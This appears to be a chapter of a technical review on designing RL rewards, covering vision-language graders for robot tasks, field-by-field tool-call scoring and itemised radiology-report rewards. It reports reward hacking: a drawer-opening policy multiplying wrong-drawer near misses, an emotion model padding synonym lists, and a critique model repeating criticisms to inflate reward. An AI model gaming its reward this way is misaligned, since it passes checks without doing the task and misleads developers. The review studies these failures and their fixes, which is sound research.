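Recent robotics projects often replace the similarity score with a generative model that takes a recording and an instruction and outputs a verdict or a grade. Such models can in principle relate one frame to another, which CLIP can't do because it compares one image with one sentence. They still produce false positives. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a recording that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead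 of placed on it. The model also gave only 2 out of 5 to a recording in which a robot opened a drawer as instructed.

These are hand-picked examples, but such errors can ruin training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using rewards from a pretrained vision-language model that had no training for the task. The predicted reward rose steadily, but the agent never completed the assembly.

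A stricter threshold can help, as in BiMI. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge 16-frame recordings of a robot. The model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so *VLAW* accepted a recording only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false positives. A stricter threshold works as long as false successes get lower probabilities than real ones.

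In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a recent model for judging robot recordings. In one set of recordings, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of the failures in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the real successes.

The table shows results in simulation, as changes in percentage points, and on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per row. The completion signal comes directly from the simulator and is always correct about which drawer is open.

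| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| Robometer on altered images | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

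Training with Robometer raised the robot's success rate, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the training worked. Training with RoboReward-8B, a different grader, also raised both rates.

Checking Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. On the initial policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539, little better than guessing, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure was. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures, so the AUROC against the rest must have been about 0.91. In most of those, the robot achieved very little, which is easy to recognise.

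Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for training that penalises moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty gives an attempt τ with reward *r* a probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\eta},$$

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the initial policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, which is close to the actual rates. Let these outcomes have invented rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, with η at 0.5. The formula then gives 35% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 42% other failures. The reward ranks success highest, yet opening the wrong drawer becomes more common, because it only has to score better than the attempts it replaces.

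This rule requires only attempts by the initial policy, so developers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues applied it to a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone, and predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause problems. In that arrangement, training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69%, while the rate did not rise in the other two.

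Stronger models have probably removed many of the cruder false positives. Rewards from the largest version of CLIP could train a robot to kneel when those from smaller versions couldn't, and Robometer gives low scores to most attempts that make no progress. But kneeling and opening a drawer are too different for these results to show how large the improvement has been. Near misses remain, and they are the failures that training is most likely to multiply.

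For the drawer, Luo and colleagues fixed the problem without a better grader. They re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, then had Robometer score the new images. In these images, opening the wrong drawer looked like doing nothing. This worked about as well as the completion signal, as the last row of the table shows. The method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene and a way to identify the object that the instruction names. Luo and colleagues trained the policy they tested on the real arm entirely in simulation, so they never had to alter real camera images.

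## Rewards that check details separately

In the drawer task, Robometer became a more useful grader once the images showed changes only to the objects named in the instruction. Developers can do something similar with text by giving each important detail its own check. A wrong dose then fails its check completely, instead of slightly lowering an average over all the words.

### Exact numbers and looser wording

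This is easiest when the output already consists of fields. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, train small language models to call software tools. A call names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments, such as a date or a web address. The reward compares the model's calls with reference calls in four steps:

1. An output in the wrong format gets −1, and the comparison ends there.
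2. The program pairs each call with the most similar reference call to the same function.
3. It compares the arguments of each pair. Numbers and true-or-false values score 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Text gets a ROUGE-L score from 0 to 1, which depends on how many words it shares with the reference in the same order.
4. It averages over all the arguments that occur in either call, so a missing or superfluous argument scores 0.

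If *K(p)* and *K(g)* are the argument names in the model's call *p* and the reference call *g*, and *s* is the score for one argument, then

$$\text{sim}(p,g) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K(p)\cap K(g)} s(p_k,g_k)}{|K(p)\cup K(g)|}.$$

Suppose a program turns the hospital sentences into six fields: whether the drug was given, the drug, the dose in milligrams, the giver, the recipient and the time. The wrong-dose copy matches on every field except the dose, so it scores 5/6, or 0.833. The negated copy fails only on whether the drug was given, so it also scores 0.833. The correct paraphrase gets the same score, because "ahead of surgery" shares no words with "before the operation". If an encoder compares the times instead and gives them a similarity of 0.85, the paraphrase's score rises to 5.85/6, or 0.975.

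The earlier BERTScore example assumed similarities of 0.98 for words in a near copy, 0.80 for a wrong number and 0.90 for words in a paraphrase. With these values, the wrong-dose copy scores (11 × 0.98 + 0.80)/12 = 0.965. In the negated copy, every word of the reference has a match at 0.98, so recall is 0.98, but "did" and "not" are extra. If each extra word matches at only 0.70, precision is (12 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.70)/14 = 0.94, and F1 is 0.96.

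| Score | Paraphrase | Wrong-dose copy | Negated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Fields, with shared words for text | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Fields, with an encoder for text | 0.975 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Only the last design ranks the paraphrase first. In a GRPO group of one paraphrase and three copies with the wrong dose, it gives the paraphrase an advantage of +1.73, while BERTScore gives it −1.73.

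In long records, a near copy with a wrong detail can still outscore a faithful paraphrase, because the fields are averaged. Suppose a record has 60 fields and half of them are text. A faithful paraphrase that scores 0.85 on each text field gets 0.925 overall, but a near copy with one wrong dose gets 0.983. Setting the reward to zero for any wrong number would prevent this, but a policy that always gets some number wrong would then receive no guidance.

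The score also depends on the data type. If the dose is stored as the text "15 mg", then "50 mg" scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches.

Ni and colleagues compared rewards on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. BFCL and ACEBench are benchmarks for tool calls, and the figures are scores out of 100:

| Reward | BFCL | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.6 | 39.0 |
| All or nothing | 51.1 | 35.7 |
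| ToolRL, an earlier specialised reward | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| SWiRL, where a model grades each step | 51.1 | 40.3 |
| Field by field | 51.7 | 53.0 |

The large gain is on ACEBench, which expects calls in a different syntax from the training data, so the model had not just memorised a format. The reward also takes little compute, since it needs no second model.

The reward's advantage over an exact comparison is that it gives partial credit. For example, a correct call that left out an optional browser setting got 0.5 instead of 0. But a call with one right and one wrong number would also get 0.5, even if the wrong number made it useless. The experiment doesn't show that the reward catches small errors better than an exact comparison, which catches all of them.

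### Matching the findings in a medical report

Details in free text have to be extracted before a program can compare them. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The researchers used GRPO to train RadAgent, an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans with the help of ten specialised tools. For each report, a 30-billion-parameter model lists the abnormal findings in the agent's version and in the radiologist's. It labels each finding as fully matched, partly matched or missed, then checks its labels in a second pass. The right disease in the wrong location is a partial match and counts half.

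Let the agent's report contain *C* abnormal findings, of which $M_C$ match fully and $P_C$ partly, and let *G*, $M_G$ and $P_G$ be the same counts for the radiologist's report. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{M_C + 0.5P_C}{C}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{M_G + 0.5P_G}{G},$$

and F1 combines the two as usual. The reward adds this F1 to a second one, from a classifier that detects 18 common conditions in the text of a report. Smaller terms reward sensible use of the tools.

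If a radiologist lists four findings and the agent puts one in the wrong lung, precision and recall are both 3.5/4, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.875. This drop doesn't depend on the length or wording of the report, unlike a drop in BERTScore.

With half credit, though, an agent that leaves the finding out gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.857, slightly below the F1 for naming the wrong lung. An agent that can't tell left from right therefore scores higher by guessing, although a surgeon might prefer the omission.

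Itemising also depends on choosing the right items. GREEN, an existing metric that uses a language model to match findings, counts normal findings as well as abnormal ones. Roschewitz and colleagues give an example in which the radiologist describes many normal structures, fluid around both lungs and kidney stones. A report that repeated the normal findings, stated that there was no fluid and omitted the stones scored 0.88 on GREEN. A short report that mentioned the fluid scored 0.22. Counting only abnormal findings reverses the order, with an F1 of 0 for the first report and 0.67 for the second.

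The extraction can lose details, just as a summary can. The instructions to the 30-billion-parameter model include a sample report with nodules of 7.1 mm in one lung and 3 mm in the other. The sample list of findings reduces these to "millimetrically sized" nodules in both lungs. If the model follows the example, the reward can't detect a wrong measurement.

The researchers compared the trained agent with CT-Chat, the model that writes its first draft. On scans from the collection used in training, the average F1 over the 18 conditions was about 16% for CT-Chat and 22% for the agent. The agent was also significantly better on scans from a different hospital. This suggests that the gain carries over to new data, but the F1 comes from the same text classifier that supplied part of the reward.

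The tools account for some of the gain, since the agent beat CT-Chat on this measure even before training. But on the other hospital's scans, the untrained agent was significantly worse than CT-Chat on a second measure, which gives common conditions more weight, and training reversed this. So training seems to have helped, but the comparisons don't show how much matching findings contributed.

In one variant, the researchers removed the reward for following a diagnostic checklist, and the agent stopped following it. Behaviour that an itemised reward doesn't cover can get worse.

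The checks also take a lot of compute. Training took 150 steps with 48 reports each, so two passes per report required about 14,400 runs of the 30-billion-parameter model.

### Marking and counting errors

Other metrics detect errors directly. xCOMET, a relative of COMET, outputs the passages it classifies as wrong, the severity of each error, and an overall score. A developer could subtract a fixed penalty for every critical error, so that good wording elsewhere couldn't make up for a wrong dose.

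This works only if the metric detects the error, and training on marked errors doesn't guarantee that. Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET still had trouble with numbers after such training. Both their experiment and the one in which Kovacs and colleagues selected translations with xCOMET used a single overall score, so a reward based only on the marked passages might do better.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RadReason*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to count six types of error in chest X-ray reports and explain each count. For training data, GPT-4 planted errors in versions of 1,000 real reports, which gave 3,968 examples with known counts. The main part of the GRPO reward for each predicted count $\hat n$, when the true count is *n*, is

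$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat n-n)^2}{2\times 0.5^2}\right).$$

An exact count earns 1 and a count that is off by one earns 0.14.

The researchers tested the model on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. Its total count had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.730 with the radiologists' total, compared with 0.640 for GREEN and 0.507 for BERTScore. The best method based on GPT-4 reached 0.750. The correlations for the individual types were lower:

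| Type of error | Rank correlation with radiologists |
|---|---|
| False finding | 0.645 |
| Missing finding | 0.596 |
| Wrong severity | 0.570 |
| Wrong location | 0.473 |
| Missing comparison with an earlier scan | 0.238 |
| Comparison that the reference doesn't contain | 0.186 |

The two errors about comparisons may be too rare in the test set to produce a high correlation. Even so, the total hides real differences. The last change to the training method raised the correlation for the total from 0.698 to 0.730 but lowered it for location from 0.533 to 0.473. A developer looking only at the total would have chosen the version that was worse at detecting a finding on the wrong side.

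The training and test reports come from the same collection, so the results don't show how the metric performs on reports from other hospitals. Li and colleagues tested it only as a metric and didn't train a report-writing model to raise its scores.

### A reward for each kind of error

Separate rewards for separate errors go back at least to Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators read long answers to factual questions and marked three kinds of problem:

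- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, judged for each part of a sentence;
- false or unverifiable statements, judged for each sentence;
- missing information, judged for the whole answer.

The researchers trained one reward model per category. They then used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that can assign reward to individual tokens, to train the policy. If reward model *k* divides the answer into $L_k$ segments and segment *j* ends at token $T_j^k$, the reward at token *t* is

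$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbf{1}[t=T_j^k]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of category *k*, and the last term discourages the policy from moving far from the initial model. In one example answer, the first sentence is false (water takes longer to boil at high altitudes) and the second is true (it boils at a lower temperature there). The first gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second gets +0.5, so training discourages only the false one.

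A simpler experiment on toxic language isolates the benefit of rewarding each sentence separately. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the whole text. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, but only to 0.130 with a single reward. Fluency also suffered less with sentence rewards. The same toxicity detector was used to compute the reward and measure the result, but this was true of both methods.

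On the factual questions, human judges found fewer problems in all three categories in answers from the model trained with separate rewards than in answers from the model trained on ordinary preferences. Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare four answers. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained one.

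GRPO usually assigns one advantage to a whole output, so systems like RadAgent add their separate scores together and lose the information about where in the output each score applies. Adding more scores can also make training worse. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos and tested five rewards. Rewarding both accuracy and correct format worked better than rewarding accuracy alone, but using all five rewards reduced performance. The researchers think the rewards interfered with each other.

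### Long lists and repeated points

The emotion model also learned to exploit its accuracy reward by writing long, redundant lists of emotions. The reward compared each list with a reference list and counted synonyms as one emotion, so adding synonyms did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance of a match.

Lian and colleagues tested three length penalties that multiply the reward. If the reference has three words and the model writes six, the penalties multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists, and the score fell only from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1. The strictest penalty caused the reward to decline during training. The mildest fails when the reference has only one word, because it divides the logarithm of the reference's length by the logarithm of the output's length and so gives zero for any longer list.

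A similar problem arose in training reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. If the reward depends only on the choice, a model can guess correctly and still write a bad critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of a specialised 7-billion-parameter model's.

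They therefore had a language model extract the main points from a human critique and from the generated one, then calculate the F1 of the overlap. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\ 1+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[F_1>0.5] & \text{if the choice is right,}\end{cases}$$

where λ sets the weight of the critique. To see whether this identifies good critiques, they labelled 49 critiques by hand and compared it with asking a model directly whether a critique was correct:

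| Model doing the check | Direct verdict | F1 of main points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. A cheap model that is useless as a judge can apparently still compare two lists of points fairly well.

The model still learned to exploit weaknesses in this check. When the researchers used recall instead of F1, it wrote too many criticisms in order to cover everything a person might mention. The training reward rose, but benchmark results got worse.

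F1 prevented this at first, since irrelevant points lower precision. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became very long and the reward for critiques rose, but its choices became less accurate. The F1 formula doesn't explain why repetition would raise the reward, so the problem was probably in how the language model counted matches. AVPO's rewards for gist and detail also led to repetition.

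Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the model that compares the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. A program could instead merge duplicates and count each point once, much as BiMI rewards each instruction once. Both remedies require recognising the same point in different words, which brings back the original problem of judging similarity.

With the repair in place, rewarding critiques improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's choices on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, up from 61.6% without the reward for critiques. But the seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is probably about 1.8 points.

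All the human critiques came from the HelpSteer3 dataset. For the other training data, an additional model predicted the reward for each critique. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and by 0.4 to 3.2 points on the six other benchmarks, so the benefit extended beyond the dataset that supplied the critiques.

The researchers also used the finished reward model to train another language model. On average, four outside judges preferred this model's answers in 52% of comparisons and those of a model trained with a reward model that hadn't used critiques in 39%, with ties in the rest. The preferred answers were shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result. Checking critiques made each training step 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% slower for one with 32 billion parameters. The researchers also had to pay for calls to GPT-5 mini.

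### Training the encoder instead

Developers can train an encoder on negated or altered sentences and keep the single similarity score instead of adding separate checks. This method needs no extractor and adds no computation when the encoder scores an output.

Cao reviews several attempts to improve how BERT and related models handle negation, with mixed results. BERTNOT, which trains the model to give a low probability to words that a negation has made wrong, helped the smaller version of BERT but not the larger one. In another study, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still had difficulty with negation after extra training on pairs that contained it.

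Such training can also damage what the encoder already does well, so one method restricts changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. Cao's reweighting avoids this risk because it applies only to tasks where negation matters. But he fitted and tested the weights for simple negation on different parts of the same collection, so the improvement may not carry over to other texts.

Earlier examples also suggest caution. Retraining only partly fixed COMET's handling of numbers, and the contradiction model that Frias tried lost most of its advantage on separately written texts.

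An exact comparison doesn't have this weakness with numbers, because it works even for a dose that never appeared in training data. For free text, though, it moves the risk to the extractor. If an extractor gets each of the six hospital fields right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it makes at least one mistake in about 11% of sentences. Random mistakes only add noise, but if the extractor makes a consistent one, such as dropping every measurement, the reward won't penalise the policy for getting those details wrong.
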